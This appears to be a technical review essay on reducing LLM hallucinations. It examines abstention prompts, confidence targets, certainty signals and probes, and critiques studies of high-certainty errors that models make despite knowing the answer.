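Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Since developers use accuracy scores to choose data, training methods and models, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy tests help hallucinations persist. They want confidence targets added to the main benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't change this if those benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Some exams for people already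 penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in advance, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so anyone comparing accuracy alone would have rejected the method.

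The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but new scoring rules would change how models behave only if developers adopted them and trained models to respond to them. Adding the rule to an existing model's prompt is a much weaker intervention.

### What the prompts change

A prompt can make a model correct an error or abstain instead, but it can also make the model abandon a correct answer. Many studies combine these effects in one score.

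There is little evidence that prompting methods correct errors. The best case here is PaLM 2's 7 percent gain from null-shot prompting, but that is a net figure, so some right answers may have become wrong. Threatening models with penalties does even less. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions covered school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. Accuracy barely changed with the penalty, and in some cases it fell as the penalty rose.

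Models facing the threats also typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, while getting more than 10 percent of answers wrong. With a penalty of 100 points, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above 100/101, or about 99 percent. A model that answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, whereas never answering would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, all trained to reason at length before answering, were among the least responsive.

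Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Moon's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Moon used 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects vary in popularity. With a confidence target of 0.75 in the prompt, the 12 checkpoints abstained on an average of 20 percent of questions. Moon then added one line to the prompt, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," and abstention rose to 91 percent.

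The models responded to the wording, not to the target. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording had large effects. At a target of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35 and 10 percent, and a line that permitted abstention without mentioning any target gave 55 percent.

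The models may have failed because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means not responding to the target. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher (0.46 and 0.31), but even they hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions when the target rose.

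Larger models may at least abstain more as the target rises. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did so, but all four still scored worse at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had abstained on every question. In another study that Moon describes, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the target was only 10 percent, which is probably far too cautious. So the near-zero abstention that Mohamadi and colleagues found isn't universal, and may depend on the questions and the wording as well as the model.

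When a model abstains, it also withholds some answers that would have been correct, which is easy to miss when a study reports only how many errors a prompt stopped. The following counts per 1,000 questions are calculated from the averages published by Feng and colleagues and by Moon, and rounded.

| Prompt | Model and questions | Errors stopped | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | ChatGPT, MMLU | 130 of 295 | 205 of 705 |
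| Self-reflection | ChatGPT, HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 140 of 325 | 115 of 675 |
| Self-reflection | ChatGPT, Knowledge Crosswords (filling linked blanks with facts) | 310 of 400 | 270 of 600 |
| "Do you need more information?" | ChatGPT, MMLU | 145 of 300 | 300 of 700 |
| "I abstain" line, target of 0.75 | Average of 12 open checkpoints, TriviaQA and PopQA | 510 of 525 | 400 of 475 |

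On MMLU, self-reflection stopped 44 percent of the errors and lost 29 percent of the correct answers. This was better than refusing at random, but it still discarded more right answers than wrong ones. Asking the model whether it needed more information did about as well as random refusal, stopping 48 percent of errors and losing 43 percent of correct answers. Self-reflection did best on HellaSwag, where it stopped 43 percent of errors and lost only 17 percent of correct answers.

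The "I abstain" line prevented nearly all the errors because it led the models to decline nearly all the questions. Of the answers they did give, 84 percent were correct, compared with about 47 percent when the same models had to answer everything. But they gave only about 75 of the 475 correct answers they could have given.

Moon found that a program could use the models' self-checks better than the models did. The program asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was true, and read the probabilities of the two possible replies instead of the model's choice between them. It rescaled these probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong, then let through only the answers that met the target. This combines a self-reflection prompt with a certainty cutoff. At a target of 0.5, the program let through 46 percent of answers, and 71 percent of those were correct, or roughly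 325 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The "I abstain" line let through fewer than 65 correct answers per 1,000.

At a target of 0.75, however, the program had no clear advantage over the line. It also needs labelled answers to questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon did the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program accepted too many wrong answers at that target and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

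## How do researchers isolate errors made with certainty despite knowledge?

Studies of abstention usually count all wrong answers together. This gives a question the model could never have answered the same weight as one where it wrongly writes "Arctic fox" after correctly answering "polar bear" to a plainer prompt. To test a method on errors of the second kind, researchers need a collection of them, and they have to show for each one that the model could have answered correctly and was certain of its wrong answer. Both facts depend on the model, so every model needs its own collection.

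Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, worked out how to tell errors despite knowledge from errors that come from missing knowledge. The same group added certainty in 2025, in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and *HACK*. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers each question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt contains three worked examples.
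2. A program keeps the questions on which all six answers match the reference. The model counts as knowing these.
3. The model answers the known questions again, this time after a different but harmless prompt with one worked example.
4. The program keeps the wrong answers. These are errors despite knowledge, or HK+ for short.
5. The program measures how certain the model was of each wrong answer and keeps those above a cutoff.

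*HACK* calls the remaining errors certainty misalignment (CM) errors, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* calls them CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

### Sorting the questions

Simhi and colleagues ran the knowledge test on three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on 65 to 67 percent of questions and wrong all six times on 29 to 32 percent. On Natural Questions, they were always right on 31 to 35 percent and always wrong on 60 to 64 percent. Errors on questions a model always got wrong count as errors from missing knowledge, or HK−. The researchers set aside the 3 to 5 percent of questions that produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

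They also varied the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, changing the number of samples, the temperature, the length limit and the worked examples. On average, any two of the eight versions sorted 92 to 94 percent of the questions the same way, except that the version with no worked examples agreed with the others on only about 80 percent.

For the second round of questions, the researchers used the demands for truth, the personas, the badly spelled student story and a fourth group of 56 prompts they call realistic. Four of these are requests for help, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" Another is an instruction that follows standard prompt-writing advice, and 50 more are paraphrases of it. The last is the student story again, which is an odd choice for this group. The experiments on certainty use only the fourth group.

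Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of the questions they knew. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues had also tried a harsher prompt with three wrong worked examples, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. That raised the rate to as much as 24 percent, but the milder prompts are better evidence, because a model that copies a pattern of wrong answers is arguably following the prompt.

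### Knowledge against certainty

Splitting errors by knowledge and by certainty gives four categories. The names in this table come from Simhi and colleagues, and the Greenland cases are illustrations.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (HK+) | Certainty misalignment: "polar bear" six times in the test, then "Arctic fox" with a high probability | Hesitation: "polar bear" six times in the test, then "Arctic fox" by a narrow margin |
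| Doesn't know the answer (HK−) | Uninformed guess: never "polar bear", and "Arctic fox" with a high probability | Informed hedging: never "polar bear", and the probability spread over several animals |

Some of the category names are misleading. A model in the "informed hedging" category lacks the information and may not hedge, since certainty is measured from its probabilities, not its wording. An "uninformed guess" could be a falsehood that the model learned thoroughly from its training text.

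The group concentrated on CM errors because of that last possibility. If a model has learned that Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox, its certainty is easy to explain, and better training data might fix the error. That explanation doesn't work for a model that has just correctly answered "polar bear" six times in a row.

### How common they are

Between 9 and 43 percent of errors made despite knowledge counted as certain when the cutoff was tuned on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The percentage varied with the model, the dataset and the certainty signal. The table gives the percentages for three of the six models.

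| Signal | Dataset | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Top-two gap | TriviaQA | 18.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| Top-two gap | Natural Questions | 42.1 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
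| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

These are shares of a share, and the absolute numbers are much smaller. Out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the base Mistral model knows about 646. It gets about 32 of those wrong under the realistic prompts, and about 6 of the 32 are high-certainty errors by first-token probability. On Natural Questions the corresponding numbers are 311, 28 and 11. Mistral never answered another 318 of the TriviaQA questions correctly, or 642 of those from Natural Questions, so CM errors probably make up less than 2 percent of everything it gets wrong. (The estimate is rough, because the certainty experiments used longer answers and stricter filters.)

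Instruction-tuned models make errors despite knowledge more often than base models do. Using a prompt about a child's school project, Simhi and colleagues collected 691 such errors and 18,916 right answers from the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, an error rate of 3.5 percent. The instruction-tuned version made 1,338 errors and gave 16,512 right answers, an error rate of 7.5 percent. Its errors also had higher first-token probabilities. About a fifth of them had a probability of at least 0.9, while about a fifth of the base model's errors had at least 0.5.

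The table doesn't show a consistent increase in the share of CM errors after tuning. Mistral's share by first-token probability rose on TriviaQA and fell on Natural Questions. The researchers set a separate cutoff for each model, and the cutoff rises when right answers also become more certain.

Size didn't make the problem go away either. Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so, on both datasets.

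### Steering as a check on the knowledge labels

Six right answers are indirect evidence of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues looked for a second kind of evidence inside the model. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of right answers (F) and at the end of wrong ones (H). They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations (E) while the model was answering:

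E′ = E + α(F − H)

They set α to 5 and applied the change to 48 attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens. The vector contains no facts about Greenland or anything else, so they reason that if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have contained the fact.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of the errors from missing knowledge. The difference appeared for all three models and all four groups of prompts. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7 to 23 percent and 2 to 7 percent, and the gap was sometimes small, as for Gemma with the student story (7.3 percent against 4.9). At least 93 percent of right answers stayed right after steering.

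This is decent support for the labels, but weaker than it looks. An error despite knowledge is, by construction, one that a change of prompt can produce, so almost any further disturbance might undo it. Running the same test with random vectors of equal length would show how much of the effect comes from the steering vector's direction. About four in five errors despite knowledge remained after steering, so failing to correct an error this way doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

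An earlier check by Simhi and colleagues has the same strength and weakness. They put an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" in front of prompts that had already produced errors. The instruction corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors made despite knowledge, but never more than 3.2 percent of the errors from missing knowledge. So a prompt can correct errors if the model knows the right answer. But the instruction also corrected 17 to 34 percent of the errors made under a very similar demand for truth, which suggests that much of the benefit came simply from changing the prompt again.

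### Do the same questions go wrong again?

Some errors will exceed any certainty cutoff by chance, and CM errors might just be these chance cases. If so, a different prompt should produce high-certainty errors on different questions.

To test this, the researchers compared the CM errors from pairs of prompts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two sets of 100 errors with 40 in common have a similarity of 40/160, or 25 percent.

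The researchers then used a permutation test to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. 10,000 times, a program draws a random subset of all the errors under each prompt, as large as that prompt's CM subset, and measures the overlap between the subsets. If certainty had nothing to do with which errors recur, the real CM subsets would overlap about as much as the random ones.

The CM errors overlapped far more than random subsets did. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues found average similarities of 26 to 41 percent for CM errors and 5 to 14 percent for random subsets when they used first-token probability as the signal. With semantic entropy, the figures were 13 to 27 percent and 4 to 10 percent. An overlap as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 0.8 percent of the time. TriviaQA gave similar results.

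So CM errors aren't just noise. Whether they are a distinct kind of error is harder to establish, because the least certain errors also recur. Simhi and colleagues measured this on two prompts, the school project and the student story. The TriviaQA similarities, in percent, were:

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | CM errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.1 | 22.6 | 28.2 |
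| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.3 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 8.0 | 14.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 8.1 | 19.4 | 35.7 |

For the base models, most of the excess over random subsets also appears among the least certain errors. This is probably because a question that is hard for a model under one prompt is also hard under another, and the model's certainty stays similar too. The instruction-tuned models provide stronger evidence that high certainty is special, since their CM errors recurred about twice as often as their least certain ones.

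Errors made despite knowledge mostly don't recur across models. Even on questions where two models both had the relevant knowledge, their errors were only 9 to 16 percent similar, so a list of Llama's errors would be a poor test set for Gemma.

### The choice of prompts

The researchers searched for these errors with prompts they chose, and they name this as a main limitation. Errors in ordinary use might have other triggers and properties.

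In reply, the researchers searched logs of real conversations and found similar requests, such as "Hi, can you help me with some math?" They also reworded the school-project prompt and got much the same certainty curves from Mistral. In a small study, four graduate students rated prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). Each student saw 12 questions with three kinds of prompt. The help-seeking and student prompts averaged 2.56, prompts designed to break a model's safety rules averaged 3.60, and neutral personas averaged 2.33.

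The study shows that the prompts are less leading than an attack, but that is an easy standard to meet. A rating of 2.56 is about halfway between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral". When Simhi and colleagues looked at the five prompts individually, only two were clearly more neutral than the attacks, though each prompt had few ratings.

The number of worked examples is a more serious concern than the tone. It changed along with the wording, as in the Greenland case, and two findings suggest that it caused some of the errors. Removing all the examples from the knowledge test changed its results more than any other variation did, and the tone of the later prompts barely affected the error rates. But the wording probably matters too, because two groups of prompts produced errors on substantially different sets of questions (29 to 47 percent similarity). Testing a plain prompt with one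 example would separate the two effects.

### Grading mistakes

One of the forty answers checked by hand was wrongly graded, and such mistakes won't be spread evenly. Right answers tend to look certain, so a right answer marked as wrong is more likely than a real error to end up among the CM errors.

Suppose that 25 of 1,000 answers graded as wrong are actually right, the rate in the hand check, and that 80 percent of right answers are above the cutoff. Then 20 of them would count as CM errors. At Mistral's rate of 17.6 percent, there would be 176 CM errors, so about one in nine would be a grading mistake. If 10 percent of the answers graded as wrong were right, which a check of forty is too small to rule out, 80 of the 176 would be grading mistakes.

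Simhi and colleagues tried to filter out correct answers that had been graded as errors. They removed answers that contained a synonym of the reference answer, shared more than half its word stems, differed from it by only a couple of letters, or consisted of its first word. These and a few other rules removed between 10 and 45 percent of the errors, no doubt including some real ones. The true share of grading mistakes is therefore probably well below the worst case.

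But no filter of this sort can recognise a correct answer that differs from the reference. Two of the six examples of CHOKE errors printed in the paper are doubtful for this reason. For a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area, the reference is "biodiversity" and Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term for that measure. For a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the reference is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake.

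### What six right answers prove

The procedure counts a model as knowing a fact when its answers are stable, which is a practical but narrow definition. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum and study only its two ends.

Some questions may pass the test by luck. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly each time, all five samples will be right 59 percent of the time. A later error on such a question would show shaky knowledge more than a contradiction. The robustness test partly addresses this. Excluding the version without examples, the other versions must have agreed on roughly 96 to 98 percent of questions. But the remaining 2 to 4 percent is about as large as the share of all TriviaQA questions that turned into errors despite knowledge, around 3 percent.

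The test can also miss knowledge a model has. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which models encoded a fact internally but still failed to produce it every time. Some of the HK− errors that steering corrected may be cases like this.

A different definition avoids the second prompt. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a correct answer. They counted a wrong answer as a "commitment failure" if these tokens had a combined probability of at least 20 percent. In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and "C" together have about half of the probability, but the single most likely token is "Mos", with 31 percent, so the model starts to write "Moscow" instead.

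By this measure, commitment failures made up 16 percent of errors in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 33 percent at 8 billion and 47 percent at 70 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend, from 16 percent at 0.8 billion to 41 percent at 72 billion. This partly answers the objection that Simhi's models, at 7 to 27 billion parameters, are too small to be informative. The larger Llama models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures (780 against 401, on 3,000 questions each).

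However, the definition of a commitment failure is loose. In about four-fifths of these failures, the model chose a correct first token and then went wrong, as when it answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Giving "Adam" a high probability is weak evidence of knowing about Adam Smith. The stricter cases, in which the model had the right answer available but began with a wrong token, made up only 3 to 10 percent of all errors. Yeom and colleagues also count errors at any level of certainty, so their percentages aren't comparable with the 9 to 43 percent for CM errors.

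### Where certainty begins

Any certainty cutoff will leave some errors above it unless the model is more certain of every right answer than of every wrong one. Some CM errors are therefore almost guaranteed, and the interesting questions are how many there are and how certain the model was.

The share of errors that count as high-certainty depends on the signal used to measure certainty. Semantic entropy puts 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors on Natural Questions above the cutoff, half as many as first-token probability does. Simhi and colleagues argue that high-certainty errors persist with all three signals and over a wide range of cutoffs. Their curves support this, although a stricter cutoff leaves fewer such errors.

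Second, answers classed as "high certainty" sometimes have fairly low probabilities. In the examples that Simhi and colleagues print, the base models gave their wrong answers first-token probabilities of only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. Semantic entropy was zero or close to it in all three cases, so the sampled answers nearly all had the same meaning, and the low probabilities may partly reflect different ways of wording it.

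The examples from instruction-tuned models are more convincing. Llama gave a probability of 0.98 to its answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas, and Mistral gave 0.99 to its answer that J.K. Rowling published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. In the knowledge test, each model had given the reference answer (hydrogen chloride and Scholastic, respectively) every time. Almost any reasonable cutoff would let these two errors through.

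## Which family does better on ordinary errors, and which on high-certainty errors?

When Simhi and colleagues compared the two families, certainty-based methods did well on errors in general, while prompting methods did well on only some measures. Both did much worse on high-certainty (CM) errors, and prompting did worst. Probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is wrong, did best on these errors.

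Part of this result was nearly inevitable because the researchers picked the CM errors for their high certainty. How much of it was inevitable depends on the details of the test.

### The CM-Score

Simhi and colleagues measure success on CM errors with the CM-Score:

CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

C is the set of CM errors and M is the set of errors that a method stops, so the score is the share of CM errors stopped. The strict version includes only errors that count as certain on all three signals (first-token probability, top-two gap and semantic entropy). The flexible version, CM-F, includes any error that counts as certain on at least one.

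Suppose a model makes 100 errors despite knowing the correct answers. Of these, 40 count as certain on at least one of the three signals, and 12 on all three. A method that stops 18 of the 40, including 3 of the 12, scores 18/40 = 0.45 on the flexible version and 3/12 = 0.25 on the strict one.

Requiring signals to agree helps when one of them is misleading. Llama's probability of 0.98 for "hydrogen gas" is probably such a case, because the right answer, "hydrogen chloride", seems to begin with the same token. The first-token probability then wouldn't show which answer the model was more likely to give. But semantic entropy was almost zero, so the sampled answers agreed in meaning, and this still looks like a high-certainty error.

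The comparison covers only questions that the model answered correctly in the knowledge test, so "errors in general" means errors made at any level of certainty despite having the knowledge. It excludes errors from missing knowledge, which are far more common.

### The methods

| Method | How it works | Use of labelled answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Blocks an answer if repeated answers vary too much | To set one cutoff | All six |
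| Predictive entropy | Blocks an answer if the sampled answers have low probabilities | To set one cutoff | All six |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model about its own answer | None | Three instruction-tuned |
| Null-shot prompting | Tells the model to use examples that don't exist | None | Three instruction-tuned |
| Linear probe | Blocks an answer if the activations resemble those of past errors | To learn thousands of weights | All six |
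| CM-tuned probe | Works like the linear probe, but sees more CM errors in training | To learn thousands of weights | All six |

The linear probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activations x at the last token in the model's 15th layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w holds the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the probe gives high probabilities to known errors and low ones to known correct answers. The researchers trained the probe on a random half of the data.

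The training data for the CM-tuned probe repeats CM errors until they make up 65 percent, but the paper doesn't specify whether that means 65 percent of the errors or of the whole training set. If a training set had 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors, 287 of the errors would be CM errors at the rate for instruction-tuned Mistral on Natural Questions, measured by first-token probability. Each CM error would have to appear between four and five times for CM errors to make up 65 percent of the errors, or about 11 times for them to make up 65 percent of the whole set.

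### The results

On Natural Questions, the certainty-based methods had high accuracy both overall and on errors in general, but a much lower CM-Score. The prompting methods had the lowest CM-Score and the largest drop. The linear probe scored nearly the same on every measure, with only a slightly lower CM-Score. The CM-tuned probe did best on CM errors.

These are averages over the models and prompts, and the paper shows the individual scores as bar charts. The only difference it reports as a number is the tuned probe's 1 to 5 percent lead over existing general-purpose methods. This is presumably its lead over the ordinary probe, since the ordinary probe was ahead of the other methods. On TriviaQA, certainty-based methods again did worse on CM errors than on the general measures, and the tuned probe again had the highest CM-Score.

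The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi and colleagues) reports the same pattern, with existing methods doing worse on CHOKE errors than on others and a probe doing better. *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations* (Barez, Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) also reports it and uses the name CC-Score. But the same research group wrote all three papers, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

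On ordinary errors, confidence-based methods also did better than prompt-based ones in earlier studies. When Tomani and colleagues rejected the quarter of Llama 2's TriviaQA answers with the highest semantic entropy, they stopped about 65 percent of the errors and lost about 18 percent of the right answers. In tests by Feng and colleagues, self-reflection did best on HellaSwag, where it lost a similar share of right answers (17 percent) but stopped only 43 percent of the errors. The two studies used different models and questions, and uncertainty scores work best on trivia, so the true gap may be smaller.

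Good overall accuracy can also be misleading. Simhi and colleagues used the school-project prompt on Natural Questions to collect 2,767 errors and 13,566 right answers from instruction-tuned Mistral. A method that never blocked anything would be 83 percent accurate on that set. For the base Gemma model, with 797 errors and 12,916 right answers, it would be 94 percent accurate. If the comparison kept these proportions, a prompt could do well on overall accuracy and on right answers by changing very little.

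### Were the certainty methods bound to fail?

A certainty-based method blocks an answer if its certainty is below a cutoff, and an error counts as a CM error if its certainty is above a cutoff. If the method and the definition of a CM error used the same signal and the same cutoff, the CM-Score would be zero, however good the signal was.

Simhi and colleagues avoided that extreme by selecting the errors with three signals and testing two other scores, sampling diversity and predictive entropy. But all five measures are closely related. Short answers with the same meaning often have the same wording, so when semantic entropy is near zero, sampling diversity will usually indicate high certainty too.

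The percentages for the base Mistral model on Natural Questions give a rough idea of how much the selection matters. The top-two gap rated 42.1 percent of the errors as certain, and semantic entropy rated 20.0 percent. If semantic entropy were tested with the same cutoff, it would score zero on the strict version, because it rated every error in that set as certain. The flexible set contains at least 42.1 percent of all the errors, and semantic entropy would let through only the 20.0 percent that it rated as certain, so it would stop at least 22.1/42.1, or 52 percent, of the flexible set.

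So the same method could score zero or more than 0.5 on one model's errors, depending only on which version of the CM-Score the researchers used. For instruction-tuned Mistral, however, the same calculation doesn't guarantee a score above zero even with the flexible version, because semantic entropy rated more errors as certain (31.2 percent) than either of the other signals did.

In the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues concede that uncertainty-based methods "are expected to struggle" with high-certainty errors, but they argue that the methods miss these errors whatever the signal and cutoff. As evidence, they tested sampling, predictive entropy and first-token probability on six models. All three missed a notable share of the errors, and sampling missed the most. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also block more correct answers, many of which have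 low certainty.

This is evidence against the idea that a better certainty score would solve the problem, although testing three related scores can't rule out every possible one. It doesn't justify ranking certainty-based methods below probes, because their low CM-Score mainly reflects agreement among different certainty signals. Still, a service that relies on a certainty cutoff will let these errors through, even if that follows from how the errors are defined.

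### Why did prompting come last?

The definition of a CM error does not imply that prompting will fail on it. A model can be very certain of "Arctic fox" and still reply "False" when asked whether that answer is true. Prompting's last place is therefore more informative than the low score of the certainty-based methods.

High certainty makes an answer harder for any prompt to change. If a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.45 and the right one 0.40, a new prompt has to shift the ratio between them by only about an eighth. Mistral gave a probability of 0.99 to J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which left at most 0.01 for the correct answer, Scholastic. A prompt would have to shift that ratio by a factor of at least 99. This applies to null-shot prompting, which changes the text before the answer. Self-reflection asks about an answer the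 model has already given, so its failure needs another explanation, such as the model's tendency to confirm what it has just written.

The model also made some of the errors despite already having a prompt of this kind. The prompt based on standard prompt-writing advice told the model to "base your response on verifiable facts" and not to speculate. This prompt and its paraphrases make up two of the seven groups of prompts in the experiment. Such errors are probably harder than average for another instruction to fix.

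The plain prompt from the knowledge test, however, would have corrected every CM error in the collection, for a CM-Score of 1. That score is as circular as the zero for certainty-based methods, because the researchers kept only questions on which the plain prompt worked. But it does show that changing the prompt can correct CM errors, even though the two prompts tested in the experiment mostly didn't.

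Those two are a small sample of prompting methods. Null-shot prompting is an especially odd choice, since it was introduced as a way to exploit hallucination. Chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its draft against separate questions, might have done better. The experiment also left out confidence targets and explicit permission to answer "I don't know". Such permission can make models abstain on most questions, so it might well have produced a high CM-Score but far fewer right answers.

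The averages also cover different models. Those for certainty-based methods and probes include three base models and three instruction-tuned ones, while those for prompting include only the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models are more certain when they are wrong, which could make their CM errors harder to stop, although the share of errors above the cutoff doesn't consistently rise with tuning. Comparing all the methods on only the three instruction-tuned models would remove this difference and might narrow the gap between prompting and certainty-based methods.

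Finally, a self-check loses points when it is right and the grader is wrong. If a model correctly accepts "species richness" as another term for biodiversity, this counts as a missed error in the CM-Score. If one in nine of the CM errors were such a grading mistake, as the hand check of forty answers could imply, a self-check that judged every answer correctly would score only about 0.89. This effect is too small to explain a large drop, but it lowers the scores of the methods that judge truth best.

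Despite these objections, there is reasonable evidence that generic self-checking requests and null-shot phrases defend poorly against CM errors. There is much weaker evidence that prompt-based methods as a family do worse than certainty-based ones.

### How much did the training data help the probes?

The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, from the same model and dataset used to test them. The certainty-based methods used such labels only to set a cutoff, and the prompts used none.

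A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on several certainty scores at once. Chauhan and colleagues built such classifiers, which often improved on the best single score by only a few hundredths. They tested errors in general, but the result suggests that labels alone don't make certainty scores much more useful. A classifier that uses only certainty scores would also have trouble with errors where all of those scores indicate high certainty.

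Simhi and colleagues also checked whether a probe learns only features specific to one prompt. They took up to 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers from one group of prompts, such as the demands for truth, and trained a similar linear classifier on 70 percent of them. They then tested it on another group, such as the personas. For Llama on TriviaQA, it performed within 5 percent of a classifier trained on the target group itself, and results were similar for the other models and Natural Questions. This is fairly impressive, because the groups of prompts produce errors on substantially different questions. But they didn't report results for CM errors separately or test a probe trained on one dataset on the other.

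Probes transfer less well between models. A probe trained on a general set of errors was worse at detecting a model's own errors than one trained on that model's answers. Developers would therefore need to collect and grade answers again for each new model. To use a probe, developers also need access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't provide if they sell the model only through an online interface.

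The ordinary probe's performance hardly dropped on CM errors. A model's activations determine its token probabilities, so a probe could be recovering only the model's certainty. Such a probe's performance would have dropped as far as that of the certainty-based methods. The activations must therefore hold some information about errors that the certainty scores miss. That information may not be about truth, however. Under any one prompt, the errors and the right answers come from different questions, so the probe could be learning which questions are likely to produce errors.

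The extra gain from tuning is less convincing. Unless the researchers rebalanced the training set afterwards, repeating CM errors in it makes errors outnumber right answers by two to one or almost four to one, depending on how the 65 percent is read. A classifier trained on mostly errors will tend to flag more answers of every kind. Some of the gain could come from this rather than from better recognition of CM errors, and lowering the ordinary probe's cutoff might have had the same effect.

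The gain is also small given how few errors it is measured on. With the school-project prompt, the base Mistral model made 691 errors on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy rates about 11 percent of this model's errors as certain, so the strict set can hold no more than about 77 of them, or 39 after setting half aside for training. With 39 errors, stopping one more raises the CM-Score by 2.6 points. Averaging over six models and many prompts makes the result steadier, but the same questions keep recurring, which limits the improvement. Simhi and colleagues also describe the gains as slight.

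### The cost in right answers

The CM-Score gives credit for abstention, so a method that refused every question would get a perfect score. A method that refused 30 percent of questions at random would score about 0.30 and lose 30 percent of the right answers. The CM-Score is therefore informative only when compared with the false-alarm rate, and a method is useful to the extent that its CM-Score exceeds that rate.

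In the tests by Feng and colleagues, self-reflection wrongly rejected 29 percent of ChatGPT's right answers on MMLU. If it rejected right answers at the same rate in the tests by Simhi and colleagues, a CM-Score of 0.29 would be no better than refusing at random. Simhi and colleagues do report accuracy on right answers beside the CM-Score, which guards against the crudest form of this problem, where a method scores well by refusing everything.

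Even a small drop in accuracy on right answers could cancel the gain from stopping more CM errors, because right answers are so much more common. Of the 2,767 errors that instruction-tuned Mistral made on Natural Questions, roughly 790 would count as certain by first-token probability. Raising the CM-Score by 5 points, the top of the range for the tuned probe, would stop about 40 more of these certain errors. But with 13,566 right answers, a drop of only 0.3 points in accuracy on right answers would block about 40 more of them. The researchers expected tuning to have little effect on overall accuracy, but a drop this small would look negligible on a chart.

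### Using a prompt and a detector together

Using a prompt to prevent some errors may make it harder for a certainty cutoff to catch the rest. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers made hallucinations less frequent, but it also obscured the signals that detectors use and made various detection methods less effective.

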